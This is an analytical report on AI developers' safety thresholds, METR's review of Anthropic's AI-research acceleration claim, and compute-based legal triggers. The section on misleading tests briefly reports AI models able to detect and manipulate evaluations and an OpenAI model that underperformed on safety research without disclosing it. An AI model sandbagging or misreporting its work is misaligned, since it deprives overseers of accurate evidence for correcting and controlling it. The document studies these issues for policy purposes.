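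In May Anthropic revised this threshold to "better track the threat model of concern". A model now crosses it if it can replace the rare human expertise that is the main barrier to making new weapons. Anthropic imagines a team that has millions of dollars and includes recent PhDs from leading universities, but would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it makes recruiting that specialist unnecessary.

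Mowshowitz accepts this as a reasonable main scenario but objects that the threshold now ignores other routes. For example, a model might let a group of ordinary biologists test many more designs without replacing any leading specialist. The revision did tighten the threshold in one respect, by lowering the damage required from far more than COVID-19 caused to a comparable amount or more.

The new wording also fixes the baseline by comparing the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. If testers instead compared each model with its predecessor, a series of small improvements could make weapons much easier to build without any model reaching the threshold.

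The safeguards for the upper threshold have weakened more clearly than its wording has. In March 2025, Anthropic expected the highest weapons threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards. For the current upper threshold, it plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses. The recommendations for the industry now include security that can resist routine operations by leading state hackers.

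Anthropic has never set a capability threshold for cyberattacks. In 2025 it placed them under "ongoing assessment", partly because the same skills help defenders. Mowshowitz finds it odd that cyberattacks are still missing from the main dangers, though he understands the argument that they may not be catastrophic enough by themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability, although no tier required it to.

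### OpenAI's missing lower tiers

OpenAI's first framework had four tiers: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The April 2025 version kept only the top two, which OpenAI described as clear thresholds tied to specific commitments. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous and needs safeguards before release. A Critical model could open new routes to severe harm, so it also needs safeguards during development.

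The two lower tiers, Low and Medium, were of little use as triggers, since OpenAI could release a Medium model and most useful models would soon have reached that tier. But the public could use them to see how far a model was from High. The new scheme drops them, so a model just short of High now gets the same result as a harmless one.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had previously said it would release nothing above medium risk, would now consider releasing a high-risk model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The change was smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards. OpenAI could already release a model with High capabilities if it judged that safeguards had brought the risk down to Medium. Under the new rule, OpenAI decides whether the safeguards are sufficient without grading the remaining risk.

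OpenAI also made two more substantial changes. It moved political persuasion out of the framework and into its ordinary rules for users, and it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's thresholds therefore already depended partly on competitors ten months before Anthropic's rewrite.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, raised moderate concerns about the cyber thresholds and noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. That response became urgent in August 2026, when an unreleased model called Astra approached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Within two weeks, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's new monitoring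 increased its computing needs by about 20 per cent.

The reviewer had identified a real gap, though OpenAI would have had to guess in early 2025 which controls a 2026 hacking model would need, and a detailed list might have been wrong. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, now describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release. This separation suits a Critical model, which can do damage before any customer has used it.

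### Why the tests mislead

A laboratory can put a model in the wrong capability tier if its tests fail to bring out the model's full ability. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or giving it several attempts and keeping the best. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models.

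A test that allows a model only one attempt at a task can greatly underestimate what a criminal could do with the model, because a criminal who can recognise a correct answer will keep trying. If a model solves a task in 20 per cent of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent.

Anthropic's first policy tried to allow for such errors with a safety buffer. Its tests were supposed to detect danger while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from it. The company later admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer. It replaced the sixfold figure with an informal estimate because the science of testing wasn't advanced enough for confident predictions.

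Tests can also become too easy. Failing a well-run test of the knowledge a weapon-maker needs is good evidence that a model is below the threshold, but passing is much weaker evidence that it is above, because answering questions about a virus is easier than growing one. Once a model passes every such test, the company can no longer rule out the danger, but it still hasn't shown that the danger exists. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated in this way.

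Experiments with people would be more informative but slow. Suppose 10 per cent of novices can complete a harmless stand-in for a weapons task without the model, and 20 per cent can with it. Researchers would need roughly 200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. By the time they had recruited and supervised 400 novices in a laboratory, the company might have released a better model.

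A model may also perform below its ability, deliberately or for other reasons. Anthropic's current policy warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it.

Weak elicitation and hidden underperformance make a model look safer than it is, while using an easy test as a proxy for a hard task can make it look more dangerous. gentic.news argues that the overall bias is towards finding that a threshold has not been crossed, because a company needs positive evidence to declare that it has. It suggests intermediate warning levels, which would make a company more cautious before it had that evidence. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds work roughly this way, and OpenAI's Medium tier could have served the same purpose.

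### Safeguards without a confirmed crossing

Companies have repeatedly switched on safeguards without establishing that a model had crossed the relevant line.

| Date | Model | Line | Company's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's CBRN-3 | Could not rule out a crossing |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's High for biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence of a crossing |
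| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's High for cyberattacks | No definitive evidence of a crossing |
| By July 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic's line for novel weapons | Below the line, but protected anyway |
| August 2026 | Astra | OpenAI's Critical for cyberattacks | Could not rule out a crossing |

The Astra case developed fastest. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had decided the night before that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities in Astra. Twenty-five days later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, the company's first to do so.

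It is often sensible for a company to apply safeguards before it has proof that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Suppose an unprotected model above the threshold would cause 100 times as much expected harm as the safeguards cost, and the safeguards would prevent all of it. They are worth having whenever the chance that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds 1 per cent. If they would prevent only half the harm, that chance must exceed 2 per cent. In either case, a company that waited until a crossing was more likely than not would act far too late.

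Later evidence has mostly supported these decisions. Astra turned out to be over the threshold. A year after Opus 4, Anthropic was much surer about its newer models. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the documentation for Mythos Preview, records that the model had probably crossed the lower weapons threshold, and gentic.news reports that Mythos 5 met it. This suggests that Anthropic's safeguards were early rather than misplaced, though it doesn't prove that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

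The tiers have succeeded in prompting caution but have worked less well as thresholds that an outsider could enforce. A company that says "We cannot rule it out" is describing its own state of mind, and a less careful company with the same test results might have ruled it out. Anthropic's 2025 policy limited this discretion by requiring the company to treat a model as over the threshold when in doubt. The current version has no such general rule. When Anthropic protected Mythos 5 against a danger it believed the model didn't pose, it was relying mainly on its own judgement.

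Activating a tier doesn't guarantee that its safeguards are running. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The gap began in the month that ASL-3 came into force. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the danger was probably lower than if the same number of exchanges had been with the public. Still, Anthropic took eleven months to close the gap, and then raised its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low". The public learned of the failure because Anthropic chose to disclose it in its *Risk Report* (2026), and Mowshowitz gives the company credit for that.

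Precaution also burdens users. Anthropic points out that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that blocks questions about toxins will sometimes stop a pharmacologist, and people with bad intentions can disguise their work as ordinary research. If companies activate a tier at the first doubt, they will therefore restrict some legitimate scientists' use of models that were never dangerous.

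On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Nine months earlier it had dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. A company can evidently pause without such a promise, but Anthropic's customers and competitors could hardly have predicted this pause from its written policy.

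### Moving a line after a harmless crossing

Mowshowitz predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its maker will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. Mowshowitz also expects a company to treat an obviously dangerous model as though it had crossed the threshold, even if it technically hasn't. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview fits the second prediction well.

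The evidence for the first half is weaker. When Anthropic turned its autonomous-replication threshold into a checkpoint, it did loosen a rule it had come to consider too strict. But it doesn't always avoid declaring that it has crossed a threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic announced it had met its AI-research threshold, even though it based this on expected progress and not on any current model.

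The case for revising thresholds is that the first ones were guesses. Nobody in 2023 had watched a model approach one, so some were bound to be wrong. A company that could never relax a rule would also have good reason to write only weak ones. Mowshowitz accepts this and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made mostly good release decisions, but objects that companies change their rules too easily, especially when a particular model is about to trigger them. Mowshowitz wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think the crossing shouldn't count, and to accept some real disadvantages in doing so.

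Both sides could accept a revision more readily if the company made it well before a model approached the threshold. If a model is already close, the company could publish the result under both the old and new wording, so that readers could see whether the change altered the outcome. Anthropic records its revisions in a public change log, and its board must approve them. But it does not have to publish a new version until the day it takes effect, so outsiders may first learn of a looser threshold when it already applies.

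## The AI-research threshold at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that can automate AI research or greatly speed it up. The danger is a feedback loop in which each model helps build a better one before people can check it. Anthropic wrote the threshold, reworded it several times, and announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. METR reviewed the company's claims during this process, so the case shows how well an outsider can tell whether a company has met a threshold it set itself.

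### From a job to a rate of progress

| Version of the policy | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| Before March 2025 | A single AI-research threshold |
| March 2025 | Lower line: fully automating entry-level AI research. Upper line: causing dramatic acceleration in effective scaling |
| February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| April 2026 | The same idea, clarified to mean progress in AI capabilities and not researchers' productivity |
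| July 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of progress, probably because of AI |

An entry-level job is a fairly definite standard, because testers can give a model a new researcher's tasks and grade the results. They can't test a single model for "dramatic acceleration" in the same way, because the pace of progress depends on everything the company does. As the emphasis moved from the job to the pace, the threshold came to describe Anthropic as a whole more than any single model.

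Under the current wording, a model counts as replacing the researchers if it could do all their work at no more than five times the cost. The alternative test, which is harder to apply, requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would expect without significant AI help. That progress must also be double the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. It must be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

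Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years' worth of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together make a ninefold improvement. A company that doubled its rate of progress would then make an 81-fold improvement in a year (nine times nine), not an 18-fold one.

### Doubled progress and doubled productivity

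The February 2026 wording could mean that AI had doubled progress in capabilities or that it had doubled researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant progress in capabilities. Twice the research labour doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments.

A simple model shows the difference. Suppose the annual rate of progress is the square root of research labour multiplied by computing power:

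progress = √(labour × compute)

If AI tools double a company's labour while its computing power stays the same, progress rises by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, because the company can design twice as many experiments but must run them on the same chips. To double progress with those chips, it needs four times the labour. A company whose researchers became twice as productive would therefore reach the threshold on the productivity reading, but on the progress reading it would have gained only 41 per cent of the required 100.

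The square root gives labour and computing power equal importance, which is only an assumption. Other exponents give very different answers.

| Exponent on labour | Progress if labour doubles | Labour needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.23 times | 10.1 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 4 times |
| 0.7 | 1.62 times | 2.7 times |

Productivity estimates therefore can't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In a METR staff note, Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with the modelling. Even if the modelling is right, a gain only slightly above twofold would multiply progress by little more than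 1.41 in the square-root model.

The claim of a fourfold productivity gain, which would exactly double progress in that model, is very strong. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets such a gain to mean that Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

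Staff give much higher figures for their own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports informal Slack polls in which Anthropic employees said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October 2026. Under the square-root model, that would make progress 3.5 times as fast. METR, which treated the polls as very loose evidence, estimated that progress was about twice as fast. The staff may have overestimated their speed, or labour may matter less than the model assumes.

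### Opus 4.6 and the entry-level line

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate entry-level AI research. If it could, it would have crossed a threshold that required Anthropic to make an affirmative case identifying the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote on 10 February that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

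The tests had begun to fail one model earlier, with Opus 4.5. The forum thread *wunan's shortform* describes that model's documentation, in which all the AI-research tests were close to saturation and heavy users reported a median productivity gain of 2x. The thread also contains doubts about that figure, since an earlier METR study found that people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their work.

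Anthropic had promised to report on the sabotage risk of any frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published such a report for Opus 4.6 without waiting for the model to cross the AI-research threshold. This was sensible because the company found it hard to judge whether a model had crossed the threshold, and the safety work no longer depended on that judgement, though this also meant that the threshold had little effect.

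Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for models that could replace an entry-level researcher. It addresses much of the same danger through a separate threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, which depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and what it can access. An inspector can probably check what a system can access more easily than whether it could replace an entry-level researcher.

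### METR's objections to the February argument

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. In May, METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

Much of the criticism concerned a survey of Anthropic's staff about how they used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the possible answers too coarse and the framing poor, and it cited its own research on how badly people calibrate their answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". A more basic objection was that the argument overlooked that AI might greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it. Anthropic's threshold covered both acceleration and full automation, but the argument properly addressed only full automation.

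METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate an important field of research, as did the absence of public reports of the model doing so. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also noted how much of the argument relied on unpublished material, including internal tests and monitoring for acceleration.

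METR's own tests were soon too easy to establish an upper limit on the abilities of one model, Claude Mythos 5. In June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that every public model METR had tested had failed, though it sometimes misread complicated instructions and made poor choices in open-ended research. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

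In its September evaluation of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR had become more dependent on Anthropic as models became too capable for outside tests to measure.

### Just under two in August

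Anthropic estimated in the public version of its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems.

The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

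Anthropic's public statement was arithmetically correct, but 1.97 is only 1.5 per cent below the threshold of 2, and nobody could measure the acceleration nearly that precisely. A reader who learned only that the figure was below the threshold might reasonably have assumed a larger gap.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that the company's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, though Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. METR also agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It called the threshold an "early warning threshold", and on that view a company can cross it well before its models become dangerous.

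### METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up

On the same day, METR published the results of a longer investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not try those models.

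| Estimate | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement | Improvement on well-specified tasks in October 2026, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | Growth in scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
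| The same index under other assumptions | The same comparison, with different choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with other developers' models included | The same change in pace, across a wider set of models | 1.4 times |

The 95 per cent interval reflects uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. METR got a lower figure when it added other developers' models, and it offered two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

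METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the largest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself.

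Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is relevant because the threshold requires that the trend seem likely to lead to more acceleration, but readers can't check it because Anthropic redacted details of the bottlenecks.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help other developers speed up. This is a serious reason, since publishing methods for faster AI research could increase the danger that the threshold exists to limit, but it would also justify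 more secrecy as the danger grew.

Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment beyond free use of the models, and it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also admitted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. These disclosures make its account more credible, but METR still depended on the company's permission.

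### Why METR's "two" is not the policy's "two"

METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's policy requires comparing the current pace with the pace Anthropic would expect now without significant AI help, and with its fastest extended pace without such help. AP (2026) summarised the finding as development proceeding "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", which omits the difference between these baselines.

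METR's own estimates show why it matters. Suppose the pace has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase. Without AI, the pace would still have risen to 1.2, so AI has multiplied it by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.67, which is below the threshold.

| Current pace, where the 2024–2025 average is 1 | Pace without AI, if AI explains 80% of the increase | Current pace divided by pace without AI |
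|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.67 |
| 2.67 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.14 |

On these assumptions, Anthropic would have to improve its models about 2.67 times as fast as in the earlier period to meet the policy's first comparison, which is within the range METR thought possible. The true ratio could be higher than the table shows if AI was already helping in 2024 and 2025, because the pace without AI would then have been slower. The ratio could be lower on the policy's second comparison, because the fastest pace without AI may have been well above the average. Brinsa also notes that a slow period for Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it was.

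METR also measured performance on well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to aggregate capabilities. METR's tests of public models suggest that a model that gets better at problems with checkable answers may improve much less at choosing a research direction.

Careful readers could therefore disagree. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from the assessment and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the line. Mowshowitz found the acceleration unsurprising, but notes that someone looking only at public models could see a jump at Mythos and otherwise little change of pace. The internal models' scores made a lasting acceleration much easier to see, but outsiders don't normally learn them.

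### Meeting the line by expectation

Anthropic made the announcement in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors in its planned share sale. Zinner compares it with the earlier versions. On 26 October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

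The day before, Anthropic had judged in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. That judgment is compatible with the later statement, which was about the company's overall pace rather than a single model.

There is a good reason to let expectations count: a rule that waited for clear proof would take effect after the models it was meant to govern were already doing research. Suppose a capability index normally rises by 12 points a year and the pace doubles to 24. The new trend would be only 3 points above the old one after three months, and 6 points above it after six. If individual models often land 3 points above or below the trend, a company may need half a year or more to recognise the change, and the research that caused it will have happened even earlier.

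However, an expectation is even harder for outsiders to check than a trend. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when it expected it. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not publish them. A regulator would have had little evidence with which to challenge the announcement, or an earlier decision not to make one.

### What followed from the crossing

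Anthropic's planned measures at this threshold mostly concern its own laboratory. It intends to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans systematic tests of its models' alignment, ambitious security research, and an internal team that finds more jailbreaks than the outside participants in its reward programmes. It plans to describe the results in its risk reports, which at least one independent expert would review.

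These plans suit the danger better than a filter on customers' questions would, because a model that speeds up research does so inside the company. Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April. The policy also recommends that every developer at this stage be able to stop even its chief executive from misusing its models, but Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting that standard alone.

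The announcement had little immediate effect. Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and its implications, and promised further reports. Two days later, Zinner had found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The pause in general releases came on 30 November, but a pause isn't among the measures the company plans at this threshold.

### Scrutiny by an outsider and judgement by the author

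The threshold gave METR a definite question to investigate. Without it, Anthropic could have kept describing its research as "significantly faster", and nobody would have had a reason to ask whether that meant 1.5 times or 1.97. Anthropic let METR see data on unreleased models and publish a less reassuring account than Anthropic's own August report. It then announced the crossing without having to wait for a model that met the threshold, and did so in a document that investors can sue over if it is misleading. Some investors may see faster research as a reason to buy shares, though, so the announcement was not purely against the company's interests.

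The charge that Anthropic was too late to recognize it had crossed the threshold is plausible but unproven. If it had crossed by 15 July, it took almost four months to announce this, and at twice the old pace, nearly eight months' worth of progress would have happened in that time. Most of the researchers who saw the evidence leaned toward thinking it hadn't crossed by then. But Anthropic admitted that it had missed an earlier acceleration, which shows that good faith wouldn't have been enough to ensure a timely announcement.

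The more serious weakness is that Anthropic both wrote the threshold and judged whether it had been crossed. Anthropic chose the baseline, held the data, decided what METR could publish and determined when its own expectations were strong enough to count. An outsider with unusually good access could establish that Anthropic was close to the threshold, but couldn't show the public whether it had crossed it. That is enough for a threshold that prompts an investigation, but not for one that triggers legal penalties from the day a company crosses it.

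Anthropic's policy suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards. One candidate is the date a new model becomes available to most of the company's staff, which METR found especially useful for placing unreleased models on a timeline. An inspector could verify this date from access records without estimating how fast the company would have moved without AI, though the date doesn't measure how much the model speeds up research.

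## What AI laws use as triggers

Anthropic both wrote its AI-research threshold and judged whether it had crossed it. A legislature that wants binding duties for advanced AI needs a trigger that companies have less control over. It could use capability or autonomy levels, but the main laws on advanced models start from simpler facts, such as how much computing power a developer used and how much money it earns.

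### Rules and standards

A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a court decides what a standard required afterwards. Rules therefore usually take more work to write, and standards take more work to apply because someone has to determine what they require in each case.

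Suppose a regulator can write a rule for $5 million and apply it for $10,000 a case, or write a standard for $500,000 and apply it for $100,000 a case. The rule costs less in total after 50 cases. Road law has millions of cases, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models, so a regulator might take years to reach 50, and by then the research behind the rule would probably be out of date.

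This favours standards for advanced AI, but rules have the advantage that companies can look them up before they act. Under a standard such as "reasonable care", a developer that learns from a court what was required has usually already caused the harm. If that harm could be catastrophic, clear rules beforehand are worth their drawbacks.

With a bright line, a company also knows exactly how far it can go without incurring a duty. Standards are harder to skirt this way, though a company may exaggerate the cost of a precaution when only it knows the true figure. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012), a later encyclopedia entry, separates the timing of a law from its level of detail. Lawmakers can therefore replace a crude line with a more detailed rule rather than a standard.

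### French firms at 49 employees

Economists have measured how companies respond to one such threshold. French firms with 50 or more employees have to create a works council and a health and safety committee, appoint a union representative and report detailed information about their staff. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found a bulge in the number of French firms with just under 50 employees and a sharp drop between 49 and 50 employees. The United States had no such bulge.

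The owner of a growing firm compares the profit from stopping at 49 employees with the profit from growing further and paying for the extra duties. In one of the paper's illustrations, the duties raise the cost of labour by 1 per cent and add a small fixed charge. A firm that would otherwise have had 52 employees stays at 49, and only firms productive enough to employ about 60 grow past that number.

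Garicano and colleagues estimated from the distorted pattern of firm sizes that the real duties cost firms as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour would. They put the total welfare loss at 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely. Much of the loss came from unemployment and from productive firms that stayed too small. These figures depend on the paper's economic model, but the drop at 50 employees is visible in the raw counts of firms.

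A compute threshold, which counts the arithmetic operations used in training, could have a similar effect on AI developers close to it. It would probably matter less to the leading companies, which would lose far more by training a weaker model than by complying. Unlike a French firm, which has to stay smaller to stop at 49 employees, an AI developer may be able to stay below a compute threshold without making its model weaker.

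### Lines drawn in computing power

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" (a risk of serious, large-scale harm) if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

California's threshold is ten times as high. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law places its heaviest duties on developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million, according to the website TensorFeed.

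A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. A common method is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, then multiply by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold. Training it on another 1.7 trillion tokens would exceed the threshold.

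An inspector can use the hardware to make a separate estimate of training compute. If each of 10,000 chips performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the cluster reaches 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. Purchase records, electricity use and cloud bills would expose a large understatement. Compute is much easier to verify than a capability tier because the estimate doesn't depend on how well testers draw out a model's abilities, and a model can't lower it by underperforming on a test.

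Compute thresholds are also perfectly ordered, since any model that reaches 10²⁶ operations has already passed 10²⁵, but they measure what goes into a model. Compute doesn't track ability closely, because a model's size, which is part of the usual compute estimate, is a poor guide to its general ability. Interface adds that ability alone doesn't determine risk, because harm also depends on where people use a system and how much control they keep.

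### Staying below a compute line

The simplest way to stay below a compute threshold is to use better training methods. Suppose the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today counts as a frontier model in California. Next year, a model with the same abilities would take about 7 × 10²⁵ operations and fall outside the state's definition. After three years, it would take about 7 × 10²⁴ and fall below the European threshold as well. The level of ability at which a fixed threshold applies would therefore rise each year.

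Developers can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from a large model's answers and may acquire much of its skill with a fraction of the computing power. They can also let a model reason for longer each time someone uses it, which can improve its answers without adding any computation to its training.

Some laws try to close these gaps by covering more of the development process. California counts the computation used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by pausing before the final stages. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. It also covered a model distilled from one of these if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law,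 and it takes effect in January 2027.

Each fix to a threshold creates another cutoff that companies can stay under. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines generally make a company responsible for a model it modifies only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company could add 9 × 10²⁴ operations to someone else's model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ and stay below that fraction.

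Officials can also make exceptions to the compute threshold. The Commission may designate a model below 10²⁵ as posing systemic risk because of, for example, its benchmark results or number of users. The developer of a model above 10²⁵ may argue that it doesn't pose such a risk. The Commission can also change the threshold, while California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027. These provisions make the trigger follow danger more closely, but they remove some of the certainty that made a compute threshold attractive.

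Compute thresholds may become national law in the United States. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, from the Institute for Security + Technology, reports that in June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would codify state laws, including California's SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. OpenAI has also called for mandatory "capability-based" national regulation. The two requests are compatible if compute determines which developers must test their models and the test results determine what they must do next. The government would still need a way to check the results.

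### Tiers that companies write and governments enforce

California already combines a compute threshold with capability tiers. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify abilities that could cause a catastrophe. The law sets the minimum harm for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but developers choose the capability thresholds. They can change these thresholds if they publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

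The EU reaches a similar result through its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers may sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They compare their test results with these tiers and judge whether their safeguards are sufficient. The Code leaves less room for a weak framework than SB 53 does because signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which must go beyond best practice, as METR (2025) notes.

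This arrangement lets the people who know most about a model write its thresholds, and the thresholds can change faster than a statute could. But a company that writes strict tiers takes on more legal risk than one that writes vague ones, so if regulators mainly punish broken promises, companies are legally safest when they promise little.

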